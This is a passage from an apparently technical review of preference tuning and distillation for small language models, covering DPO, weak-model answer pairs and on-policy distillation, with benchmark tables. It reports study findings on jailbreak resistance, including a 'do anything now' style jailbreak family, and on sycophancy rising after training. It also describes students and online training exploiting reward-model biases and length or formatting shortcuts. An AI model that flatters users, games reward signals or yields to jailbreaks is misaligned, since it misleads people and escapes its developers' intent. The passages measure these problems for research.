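| DPO corrected by GPT-3.5's labels | 0.98 | 0.96 |

About 18% of the rewrites were still unsafe, and SFT trained the student models to imitate them. Filtering helped, but plain DPO did better without it, probably because the students also learned what to avoid from the rejected answers. GPT-3.5 both labeled data for one version and scored the final test, which may have inflated that version's score, but this can't explain the gap between plain DPO and SFT.

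On 61 harmless prompts, OpenHermes scored lower after DPO (0.64) than after SFT (0.82), while Zephyr scored about the same after either. SFT can also improve safety if the rewrites are good enough, as it did for the Mistral-7B students trained on a 405-billion-parameter model's revisions.

### Judging the student's fresh answers

A fixed set of preference pairs becomes less relevant as the student model changes. For example, the pairs might teach the student to mention caffeine in a sleep plan, which it already does after the first few hours of training. By then it may have started to recommend the same herbal tea in every plan, a fault that none of the pairs contain.

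Online training addresses this by having the critic judge new answers throughout. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the current student writes two answers at each step, a language model picks the better one, and the DPO loss updates the student. Guo and colleagues found that this beat both offline training and RLHF in human evaluations on several tasks. *BPO* (2024) also reports better results from online training, using a variant that keeps the student close to the model that wrote the latest answers instead of a fixed reference.

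*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, found instead that offline DPO worked better than online DPO. Its online version sampled 16 answers per prompt and scored them with an existing reward model. The student's score stayed within 0.2 of the baseline and varied a good deal. Offline DPO with the same reward model reached about 0.6 above the baseline and stayed there. The paper's explanation is that an online student keeps producing answers that the reward model overrates, and each update makes them more common. Offline, the reward model scores a fixed set of answers, so training can't reinforce new answers that it overrates.

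That explanation can't settle the disagreement, because Guo and colleagues also used a separate model with its own biases as the critic. Those biases may have been harder to exploit, or the difference in results may have come from the tasks. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) supports the second possibility. With the training algorithm held fixed, training on the student's own answers helped mostly on tasks with a right or wrong result, such as mathematics, and made little difference on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. Sharma and colleagues tested mostly open-ended instructions, so judging fresh answers might not have changed their result much.

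Online judging also takes more computation. Three passes over 41,400 prompts require 41,400 verdicts offline, because the labels can be reused, but 124,200 online. The student must also write two new answers for each verdict. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses a compromise that needs less computation. The student writes one batch of answers before DPO begins, and a critic judges them once. The resulting pairs can be mixed with existing ones. If developers train on the two kinds of pairs in turn, they normally put the student's own answers last. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) notes that researchers seldom try the reverse order, since training would then end on answers unlike the student's own.

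### When to buy answers and when to buy judgements

The experiments so far support training the student on the strong model's answers as long as they are better than the best ones the student can write. After that, it is better to collect the strong model's judgements of the student's own answers. These judgements may also be worth collecting earlier if the aim is to suppress a behaviour, since a rejected answer shows the student what to stop doing.

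A small trial can show whether the strong model's feedback is enough. The student writes eight answers to each of 200 prompts, and the strong model picks the best of each eight. A person or a third model then compares these picks with the strong model's own answers. If the strong model's answers usually win, the student has more to learn from them. If the picks win about as often, the student can already write answers of that quality, and training on the strong model's judgements can make it do so more reliably.

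Price also matters when choosing between a stronger model's preference labels and its written answers. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) found that labels were cheaper for school mathematics. With GPT-4o, a preference label cost $0.0011 and a written solution $0.0023. A solution has to be written out in full, while a label can be very short. Labels could still cost more when the critic has a lot to read but an answer would be short to write, or when the critic reasons at length before choosing.

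Gallego's design keeps costs down by using a cheap local model to write all the text. The stronger model, whose output costs money, produces only a few tokens per answer.

### Does the rule hold for newer small models?

Raghavendra and colleagues tested how to divide a fixed budget between SFT examples and preference pairs. They did more than 1,000 training runs with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, using budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples per task. The tasks were summarising, helpfulness, following precise instructions and school mathematics. All the preference training was offline.

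With fewer than 1,000 examples, using all of them for SFT worked best. With larger budgets, it worked best to spend more of the money on preference pairs, often about three for every SFT example. On three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 examples with a quarter of them for SFT worked as well as training on 20,000 with three-quarters for SFT. At the GPT-4o prices for mathematics, the smaller set would cost about $7 and the larger about $40.

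These results support collecting answers before feedback, but they fit less well with the condition that the critic must be stronger than the teacher. In the mathematics experiment, GPT-4o supplied both the solutions and the preferences, and the preference pairs still helped. The task may explain the difference from Sharma and colleagues' result. The mathematics test was scored against an answer key, so the score didn't depend on how closely the student's style matched GPT-4o's. The base models were also newer and stronger, which was Sharma and colleagues' other condition for feedback to work.

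For conversation, the newer results are less informative about whether to use a strong model's answers or its judgements. Raghavendra and colleagues used existing datasets with human annotations for helpfulness and summarising, so they did not compare the two on those tasks. The experiment by Sharma and colleagues, which used base models from 2023 and early 2024, remains the more direct evidence for conversation.

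*OffSeeker* (2026) applies the same order to a much harder task, training agents to search for information over many steps. The student first trains with SFT, then makes several attempts at each task. The two highest-scoring and two lowest-scoring attempts form four pairs, and a pair stays in the data only if the chosen attempt scored strictly higher. This gave about 21,000 pairs for offline DPO. Using fixed pairs avoids the expense of new searches throughout training, which makes offline judgements more attractive for agents than for short answers.

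Small models still need SFT before preference training. When Raghavendra and colleagues skipped it, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on 10,000 mathematics preference pairs improved little. The pretrained model often replied with a single word or phrase, and DPO penalises a model for moving far from its starting behaviour. Lowering $\beta$ weakened that penalty and helped slightly. Using up to 10% of the budget for SFT on worked solutions before DPO improved GSM8K results by 15% to 20%, because the model was already reasoning step by step when DPO began. Models with 1 and 3 billion parameters depended on SFT even more. Preference training straight after pretraining improved them little or not at all on any of the four tasks, while SFT kept helping as the data grew.

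## Can pairs of weak answers replace a strong judge?

In distilled DPO, a strong model reads two answers and picks the better one. A cheaper method takes one answer from a small model and one from an even smaller model, and always marks the larger model's answer as preferred, so it needs no judge. On tests of general ability, this has worked as well as GPT-4o's judgements for students with 7 to 8 billion parameters. But it also made some students easier to trick into giving harmful answers, and it helped other students little or not at all.

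### Learning from the difference between two answers

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) first removed the strongest models' answers from UltraFeedback, the GPT-4-scored dataset used to train Zephyr, leaving only answers from models weaker than Llama 3. SFT on the remaining chosen answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on eight tests from 63.9 to 56.1, probably because the model learned to imitate answers worse than its own. DPO on pairs of these weak answers raised the score slightly, to 64.5.

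Their explanation is the delta learning hypothesis. SFT pulls the student towards the chosen answer, so a weak answer makes a good student worse. DPO moves the student in the direction from the rejected answer to the chosen one. That direction can be right even when both answers are worse than the student's own, as long as the chosen answer is better than the rejected one (the quality delta).

To test this, Geng and colleagues used the number of sections with bold headings, which a program can count. When a prompt asked for bolded sections, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 of them on average. The table shows the results of training on answers with a fixed number of sections.

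| Training | Sections in chosen answer | Sections in rejected answer | Sections written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three sections lowered the number of sections in the model's answers, but DPO on pairs with three sections preferred over two raised it to 81.1. Reversed pairs lowered it and equal pairs hardly changed it, so the increase came from the difference between the paired answers. This kind of training carries a risk, because a preference pair indicates which way the model should change but not how far. After training, the model put nearly every word in bold, which readers would not want.

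On ordinary tasks, the effect is much smaller when the chosen answers are no better than the student's own. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter Llama. Its average score rose by 0.4 points, and fell by 0.7 when they reversed the preference.

### The Tülu 3 recipe without GPT-4o

The main experiment modifies Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for turning pretrained Llama models into assistants. Its preference stage has three steps:

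1. Strong models such as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct answer 271,000 prompts.
2. GPT-4o scores the answers. The highest-scoring one becomes the chosen answer, and a lower-scoring one becomes the rejected answer.
3. An 8-billion-parameter student, which has already gone through SFT, trains on the pairs with DPO.

GPT-4o's scores cost about $10,000, or nearly 4 cents per prompt. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the student but had Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct write every chosen answer and the 1.5B version write every rejected one. This removed the cost of judging and cut the computation for writing the answers to about 6% of the original. They also tried two other pairs of small models.

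The table gives the average over 11 tests and the results on four of them. AlpacaEval 2 is a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for answer length. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. The last row gives the scores of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model itself.

| Preference data | Average | MATH | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
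|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the student after SFT) | 57.2 | 31.2 | 76.0 | 12.2 | 71.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 39.9 | 79.8 | 15.8 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 40.9 | 81.5 | 24.9 | 75.0 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 42.6 | 83.4 | 36.1 | 78.6 |
| Tülu 3, judged by GPT-4o | 63.0 | 42.6 | 84.2 | 32.8 | 80.4 |
| *Qwen 3B itself* | 57.5 | 63.1 | 77.7 | 17.8 | 64.0 |

The best small pair matched the Tülu 3 data. Its 0.4-point lead is too small to count as a win, particularly as it comes from the best of five random seeds, although the Tülu 3 developers also picked their best seed. The same pair of Qwen models also worked for a student from another family, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, whose average score rose from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 when trained on judged data.

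The 3-billion-parameter Qwen was about as good as the student on average and twice as good on MATH, so the student's progress in mathematics doesn't show that it learned from answers worse than its own. The results on IFEval and AlpacaEval 2 are better evidence, because the student finished well above both its own starting point and the Qwen model. The GSM8K results with the smallest pair are also better evidence. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen scores only 66.2 on that test, but training the student to prefer its answers to those of the 0.5-billion-parameter version raised the student's score from 76.0 to 79.8.

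The experiment removes strong models only from the preference stage. The student had already been trained on SFT data that included answers by GPT-4o.

To test the judge more directly, Geng and colleagues kept the two Qwen models' answers and had GPT-4o relabel the pairs. GPT-4o agreed with the ranking by size 80.5% of the time. Training on its labels gave an average of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for ranking by size alone, so using the judge on these pairs brought no gain in general ability.

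### How large the difference has to be

Qwen 2.5 comes in seven sizes from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which makes 21 pairs. Geng and colleagues trained the Tülu student on answers from each pair, always marking the larger model's answer as preferred. To measure the quality delta, they had GPT-4o score 10,000 answers by each model from 1 to 5 and compared the averages. The student's gain grew with the delta until the delta reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

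Training the student to prefer Qwen 1.5B's answers to Qwen 0.5B's helped less than the gap between the two models would predict. Geng and colleagues suspect this is because the 1.5B model is so much weaker than the student, scoring 11.4 points lower on average across the 11 tests. At the other end of the range, training on a preference for the 72B model's answers over those of the 32B or 14B model left the student worse than before.

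During training on those two pairs, the chosen and rejected answers both became less likely, which the DPO loss allows. If both answers are much better than anything the student writes, making them less likely may cause it to unlearn good behaviour. Geng and colleagues offer this as an untested hypothesis.

Once the chosen answers were about as good as the student's own, improving them further helped little. DPO with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter model helped more than SFT on answers from the 72-billion-parameter model. This seems to contradict what Sharma and colleagues found, but their students were pretrained models, while this one had already learned from strong answers.

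### Safety does not follow size

The appendix to the same paper reports six safety tests, three on refusing harmful requests and three on resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. None of the datasets changed the refusal scores much. Average resistance to jailbreaks started at 90.1 out of 100 and fell to:

- 89.2 with Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B
- 82.0 with Llama 3B over 1B
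- 79.1 with the Tülu 3 data
- 74.7 with Qwen 3B over 1.5B

The pair that was best for general ability was therefore the worst for safety. This is probably because the 3-billion-parameter Qwen is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5-billion-parameter one (it scores 57.6 against 71.1, where higher is safer), so ranking by size marked the less safe model's answers as preferred. On one family of jailbreaks, which tell the model that it can now do anything, the larger Qwen scores 49.0 and the smaller one 77.7, and the student's score dropped from 87.7 to 62.3.

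The direction of the delta can't explain every loss of jailbreak resistance. The 3-billion-parameter Llama resists jailbreaks better than the 1-billion-parameter one, yet the student trained on that pair also became less resistant. Geng and colleagues suspect the cause is the Tülu 3 prompts, which all four datasets share. If few of those prompts bring out a difference in safety, training on them can't improve safety. Whatever the cause, model size is a usable label only for qualities that improve with size.

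### Olmo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, applies the method at a larger scale. For the reasoning models, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The table shows the students' scores before and after this stage. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFBench is similar to IFEval but harder.

| Test | 7B after SFT | 7B after DPO | 32B after SFT | 32B after DPO |
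|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 66.2 | 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 81.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 69.1 | 78.6 |
| MMLU | 74.9 | 74.8 | 85.3 | 85.2 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 83.9 | 80.6 |
| IFBench | 30.0 | 28.3 | 37.0 | 34.4 |
| Safety tests | 65.8 | 67.7 | 64.8 | 65.3 |

Both students improved at competition mathematics, code and conversation but became slightly worse at following precise instructions. There was no matching run on judged pairs, so it is unclear whether a judge would have prevented that loss. The method still worked for a medium model of 32 billion parameters.

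*Olmo 3* did without a judge, but it still used a strong model, Qwen3-32B, to write the chosen answers. Qwen3-32B scores higher than even the larger student on most of the tests in the report. Even so, further SFT on its answers made the student worse, whereas DPO that preferred them to Qwen3-0.6B's answers made it better. These students had already trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples, so they may have had little left to gain from imitation.

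The developers of the 7-billion-parameter chat model used both kinds of data. The set contained 125,000 pairs ranked by model size, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1 from the answers of 23 open models, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026). Blank, Ying and colleagues also found that sycophancy more than doubled at this stage, mostly because of the pairs ranked by model size.

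### Reasoning without checked answers

In mathematics, an answer key can take the judge's place. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, asked whether even the answer key is necessary. Their student was Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model that solves 61% of the AIME 2024 problems. They compared two sets of pairs on 16,500 mathematics problems:

- DeepSeek-R1 wrote both solutions, and a check of the final answers identified the correct one as chosen and the incorrect one as rejected.
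- s1-7B wrote the chosen solution and s1-3B the rejected one, and nobody checked either.

The two s1 models solve only 18.5% and 4.8% of the AIME problems. SFT on s1-7B's solutions made the student worse, but SFT on DeepSeek-R1's made it better. DPO improved the student by a similar amount with either set of pairs.

Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected solutions and tried stronger models, up to 49 billion parameters, for the chosen ones. The student's performance in mathematics hardly changed, but it improved steadily at code and science questions, even though all the training problems were mathematical. The plateau that Geng and colleagues found may therefore depend on which tasks are tested, since a wider gap between the two models still helped on tasks unlike the training prompts.

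Lee and colleagues also had Nemotron-4B write pairs of solutions to 3,500 problems, and trained the student on each combination of right and wrong solutions. Every combination raised the student's accuracy in mathematics, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one was right. They conclude that much of what the student learns from a pair comes from the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer.

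That conclusion is hard to accept without another control. When a wrong solution is labeled as better than a right one, it has no obvious advantage in reasoning, so some of the gain may come from the training procedure regardless of how the pairs are labeled. The researchers also kept the best-performing checkpoint of each run, which can raise every score a little. Geng and colleagues reversed their pairs and saw the scores fall, which is stronger evidence that it matters which answer is preferred. Lee and colleagues report no such test for the s1 pairs.

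The last experiment varied the number of training pairs. GPT-OSS-120b, a 120-billion-parameter judge, rated solutions by s1-32B and s1-3B for qualities such as factual accuracy and whether each step follows from the last. Training on the 5,000 pairs whose ratings differed most on one quality worked about as well as training on all 16,500, and sometimes better. On hard mathematics problems, training on all the pairs gave 60% accuracy, and training on the selected 5,000 came within 0.65 percentage points of that. The most reliable criterion for selecting pairs was whether the steps followed from one another.

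This saves training computation by using the strong judge again. GPT-OSS-120b had to produce 165,000 ratings, five for each solution. The comparison also doesn't include 5,000 randomly chosen pairs, so it can't show that the judge's selection was necessary.

### Why the errors should cancel, and why they may not

Two weak models differ in many ways besides quality. Geng and colleagues argue that these other differences mostly cancel out, and prove this for logistic regression, a simple model that sorts inputs into two classes. Each model can be represented as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and a perfect model's. The cosine of this angle, $\alpha$, is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that guesses at random.

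Preference training moves the student's arrow by a small multiple of the chosen teacher's arrow minus the rejected teacher's. The first step improves the student if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, n,$$

where $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ belong to the chosen teacher, the rejected teacher and the student. The number $n$ measures how far the difference between the teachers points in the same wrong direction as the student's own errors. The left side is positive whenever the chosen teacher is the better one, however bad both are. The right side is usually close to zero, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles.

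Geng and colleagues give the example of a student that is right 80% of the time and teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time. In more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers can improve the student, but the improvement may be tiny. If the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, the formulas give a peak accuracy of about 80.2%. With further training, the teachers' errors accumulate and accuracy falls towards 57%. The language models gained far more than 0.2 points, so the theorem shows why weaker teachers can improve a student but doesn't account for the size of the gains.

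The argument depends on errors that are unrelated to the student's. Two models from the same family also have fixed differences in style, and these recur in every pair. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how much such a difference gives away. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 40%. Someone who sees only whether each answer has bullet points, and guesses when both or neither do, can pick out the chosen answer with probability

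$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert,$$

where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the two rates. Here that is 70%. The student can therefore lower its loss by learning to use bullet points, without learning anything about quality, and collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help. When many models write the answers and a judge ranks them by quality, the writer that uses more bullet points is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so the clue is much weaker. It doesn't vanish if better models really do use more bullet points.

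Curci and colleagues tested this on a preference dataset made for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced the answers with those of two models, ranked by size. The five model pairs came from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. The table gives the change in each student's average score, in percentage points. For the last column, nine models wrote the answers, which were ranked by the models' scores on three public tests.

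| Student | Many models with a judge | Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | Average of five pairs | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B-SFT | +4.80 | +0.46 | −0.14 | – |
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.15 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +1.64 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | −1.02 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | +1.14 | −2.99 | – | – |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | −0.71 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
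| Aya-23-8B | +1.77 | +0.76 | – | – |

Every student did better with the judged data than with the Qwen3 pair, and three got worse with that pair. The gap is large for the smallest students and modest for Mistral-7B, which gained more from another pair (Gemma 2 27B over 9B, +0.80) than from the judged data.

Some of the gap may come from tuning. Single-pair data needed lower learning rates than judged data, but Curci and colleagues found this out only after their first runs, which produced most of the figures for Qwen3 4B over 0.6B. Even when they searched lower rates in later runs, the other pairs fell well short of the judged data on most students.

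Length was the most obvious shortcut. With Qwen3 4B over 0.6B, the chosen answer was the longer one 82% of the time, against 55% in the judged data. The OLMo 2 pairs had almost no difference in length, and one of them, 32B over 1B, gave the largest average gain of the five pairs across the four students, from Qwen2-1.5B to Mistral-7B, that trained on all five. That gain was 0.95 points, compared with 2.54 for the judged data, so removing the length shortcut isn't enough. In one of the OLMo 2 pairs, formatting alone often revealed which answer was chosen on school mathematics problems. A simple classifier that saw only features such as bold text and numbered lists scored 83%, where guessing would score 50%. It scored 100% on another pair, which the researchers picked as an extreme case.

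During training, students learned to tell chosen from rejected answers much more reliably on single-pair data, but they did not do better on the tests. Curci and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the students exploited shortcuts. But the answers may also have been easy to tell apart because a 32-billion-parameter model writes much better answers than a 0.6-billion-parameter one. The results with nine models are more persuasive, since three of the four students improved more than with single pairs even though no judge read the answers. That experiment changed which models wrote the answers as well as how many, so it supports the shortcut explanation but doesn't prove it.

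The contrast with Geng and colleagues' results is sharpest for two closely related students. OLMo-2-7B-SFT gained 5 points from a single pair of models, as much as from judged data, while OLMo2-1B-SFT gained almost nothing. The students differed in size, but they also trained on different pairs. The 7B student trained on answers from Qwen 2.5 3B chosen over answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The chosen answers were slightly shorter on average, so the student couldn't lower its loss just by writing more. Training the 1B student on the same pair would help separate the effect of size from the effect of the pair.

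### Where a judge is still worth paying for

The case for dropping the judge is strongest in mathematics. The Tülu student scored 42.6 on MATH when the Qwen answers were ranked by model size and 40.6 when GPT-4o relabelled them. Unchecked pairs also worked for Nemotron-8B. For code, ranking by size and labelling by GPT-4o gave nearly the same results. Developers can leave out the judge for these tasks if the student has at least about 7 billion parameters, has already gone through SFT, and is not much stronger than the model that writes the preferred answers. For smaller students, judged answers from many models are safer. None of these studies tested this method on students above 32 billion parameters.

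The best Qwen pair beat the Tülu 3 data by 3.3 points on AlpacaEval 2, which tests conversation. This is encouraging, but a language model scores the test, and its judgments may be unreliable.

A judge helps with truthfulness. The Tülu student scored 62.4 on TruthfulQA when trained with GPT-4o's labels, compared with 57.7 when the same answers were ranked by the size of the model that wrote them. A larger model can state a common misconception more fluently than a small one, and ranking by size would still place its answer first.

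Pairs of weak answers are also less effective for teaching models to follow precise instructions. On IFEval, judged data led by 1.8 and 0.8 points for Geng and colleagues' two students. In Curci and colleagues' experiments, its lead over the average single pair ranged from 2 to almost 14 points. Training can also improve this skill without a strong model, because a program can check many of these instructions. The reinforcement learning stage of *Olmo 3* used rewards based on such checks and raised the 32-billion-parameter student's IFEval score from 80.6 to 89.0, well above its score before DPO.

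For safety, ranking answers by model size can mark the worse one as chosen, as it did with the two Qwen models. Judged data didn't prevent the decline either, so safety needs its own prompts as well as its own labels. To find which tasks have this problem, a developer can have a strong model judge a few hundred pairs from each before training, which would cost less than $20 for 500 prompts at the Tülu 3 price. If the larger model's answers win only about half the time on a task, its size doesn't predict quality there. If they usually lose, the pairs would train the student toward worse answers.

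## When is it cheaper to copy a teacher's word probabilities?

A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In distillation, a student model is trained to reproduce a teacher model's probabilities. These give the student a target at every word, while a preference label carries at most one bit of information per pair of answers, however long the answers are. In mathematics and code, distilling an 8-billion-parameter student took about a tenth of the GPU time of reinforcement learning and gave better results. Distillation has also helped small students with conversation and safety. It takes less GPU time only when a good teacher already exists and its probabilities can be read.

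### A target for every word

Suppose a sleep plan begins "Avoid caffeine in the" and only three words can follow. The mismatch between the teacher's probabilities $p$ and the student's $q$ is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which has a forward and a reverse version:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}, \qquad D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_w q(w)\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)}$$

The table compares two possible students with the teacher. Lower is better, and zero means a perfect match.

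| | afternoon | evening | morning | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Undecided student | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| One-word student | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.57 | 0.62 |

Forward KL is lower for the undecided student because the one-word student almost never outputs "evening", which the teacher often does. Reverse KL is lower for the one-word student because the undecided student often outputs "morning", which the teacher almost never does. A small student may be unable to match the teacher's whole distribution. Training with reverse KL then pushes it to concentrate on one of the teacher's likely outputs instead of spreading its probability over words the teacher rarely outputs.

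SFT on the teacher's answers shows the student only the word the teacher sampled, so the student would have to see many answers to learn that "afternoon" and "evening" are about equally good.

Real vocabularies are so large that software often compares only the most probable words. Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B models 40x faster with TRL* explains that forward KL then uses the teacher's top words and reverse KL uses the student's. If the software kept two words, forward KL would compare only "afternoon" and "evening", and would miss how much probability the undecided student gives to "morning".

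### Whose text the teacher scores

In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes the answers and the student learns to continue them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes and the teacher scores. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, describes a simple version:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads it once, which yields the probability it would have given to each word the student wrote.
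3. The reward for each word is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes words with positive rewards more likely and words with negative rewards less likely.

If the undecided student writes "morning", the reward is $\log(0.01/0.33)$, or −3.5. If it writes "evening", the reward is +0.4. Averaged over the student's own choices, the reward is −0.89, which is the negative of the reverse KL.

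Off-policy training trains the student only on continuing the teacher's text, but in use the student has to continue its own. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it then has to continue text of a kind its training didn't cover, and it makes further mistakes. On-policy training covers these situations because the student trains on text it generated itself.

Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. A 4-billion-parameter student treated it as an arithmetic problem and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher's probabilities penalised the words that began the mistaken line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding words. A reward based only on the final answer would have marked the whole attempt wrong without showing where the mistake began.

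### Compared with reinforcement learning

Qwen's developers used both kinds of distillation for the six smaller models in the Qwen3 family. The students first trained on text written by larger models. They then wrote their own answers and learned to match the word probabilities that Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 assigned to them. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares this second phase with reinforcement learning for the 8-billion-parameter student, starting both runs from the same model and using only mathematics and code questions. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

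| Test | After teacher's texts | Then reinforcement learning | Then on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| MATH-500 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation did better than reinforcement learning on every test shown and used a tenth of the GPU hours. With 64 attempts at each problem, the student also solved more problems in both AIME sets after distillation than before it, while reinforcement learning produced no such gain. But the gain was only one problem out of 30 in each year's set, so it is weak evidence that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve.

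The 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher, which itself went through reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab argues that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, and that distillation can skip the search once another model has found one. Distillation therefore saves the most computation for a developer who can use an existing teacher or train several students with a new one. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for the small models in a family that also handles images.

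Thinking Machines Lab reproduced the advantage with Qwen3-8B-Base. The student reached 60% on AIME 2024 after SFT on a teacher's answers to 400,000 prompts, then 70% after about 150 steps of on-policy distillation. The lab estimates that SFT alone would need about 2 million prompts in total to reach 70%. The extra SFT would take the student $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, compared with $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ for the distillation run, including the teacher's scoring. Distillation therefore needs about one-ninth of the computation if the teacher's answers already exist, and about one-thirtieth if the teacher has to write them. The SFT figure is an extrapolation, and the true figure could be higher if progress stalled.

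The lab's largest saving, 50 to 100 times less computation than reinforcement learning, comes from a test more favourable to distillation. The lab trained a model with reinforcement learning, then distilled it back into the same starting model. The student reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 steps, while the original training took 70. The student had the same architecture as its teacher, so it was certainly able to represent what the teacher had learned. The lab also had to run the reinforcement learning first to produce the teacher.

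On-policy distillation needs few prompts. In another run, the student trained on 5,120 of its own attempts at a single mathematics problem and came close to the teacher's AIME score. By contrast, a model trained on one problem with reinforcement learning often just memorises the answer.

The student's writing takes up most of each training step. The teachers only read the finished text, which is much quicker. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports 868 seconds per step with one 4-billion-parameter teacher, and 1,043 seconds with two 4-billion-parameter teachers and an 8-billion-parameter one, so the extra teachers added only 20%.

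### Restoring lost behaviour

The teacher can also be an earlier version of the student. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a company's internal documents, which improved its knowledge of the company but damaged its ability to follow instructions. The lab then had the original Qwen3-8B score the new model's answers to general chat prompts.

| Model | Questions about the company | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
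| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered most of the lost instruction-following without erasing the new knowledge. It needed no human labels, reward model or stronger teacher. SFT may not be a substitute, since the lab found that even training Qwen3-32B on its own answers made it worse at following instructions. Each batch of answers differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the model drifts from its starting point and its old answers gradually become off-policy.

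### Passing on preferences to small students

The mathematics experiments could use reinforcement learning because a program could check the answers. For conversation, the usual alternative is DPO, but it improves very small models only a little. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, found that DPO raised Mistral-7B's MT-Bench score by 0.34 points, but raised a 1.8-billion-parameter model's by only 0.07 and slightly lowered a 0.5-billion-parameter model's. They therefore trained a larger teacher with DPO and used its probabilities to pass its preferences on to the small models.

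Their first method, Dual-Constrained Knowledge Distillation (DCKD), uses ordinary preference pairs. The student trains on the chosen answer with SFT and also copies the teacher's probabilities at every word of both answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DCKD}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \alpha\,(\text{KL}_{\text{chosen}} + \text{KL}_{\text{rejected}}),$$

where $\alpha$ is a weight. The rejected answer is useful because it shows the student what an aligned teacher would prefer to write in the middle of a poor answer. Leaving it out made the students worse.

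The second method, Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment (ADPA), compares the teacher after DPO with the same teacher before it. Each possible next word $w$ gets an advantage,

$$A(w) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(w)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(w)},$$

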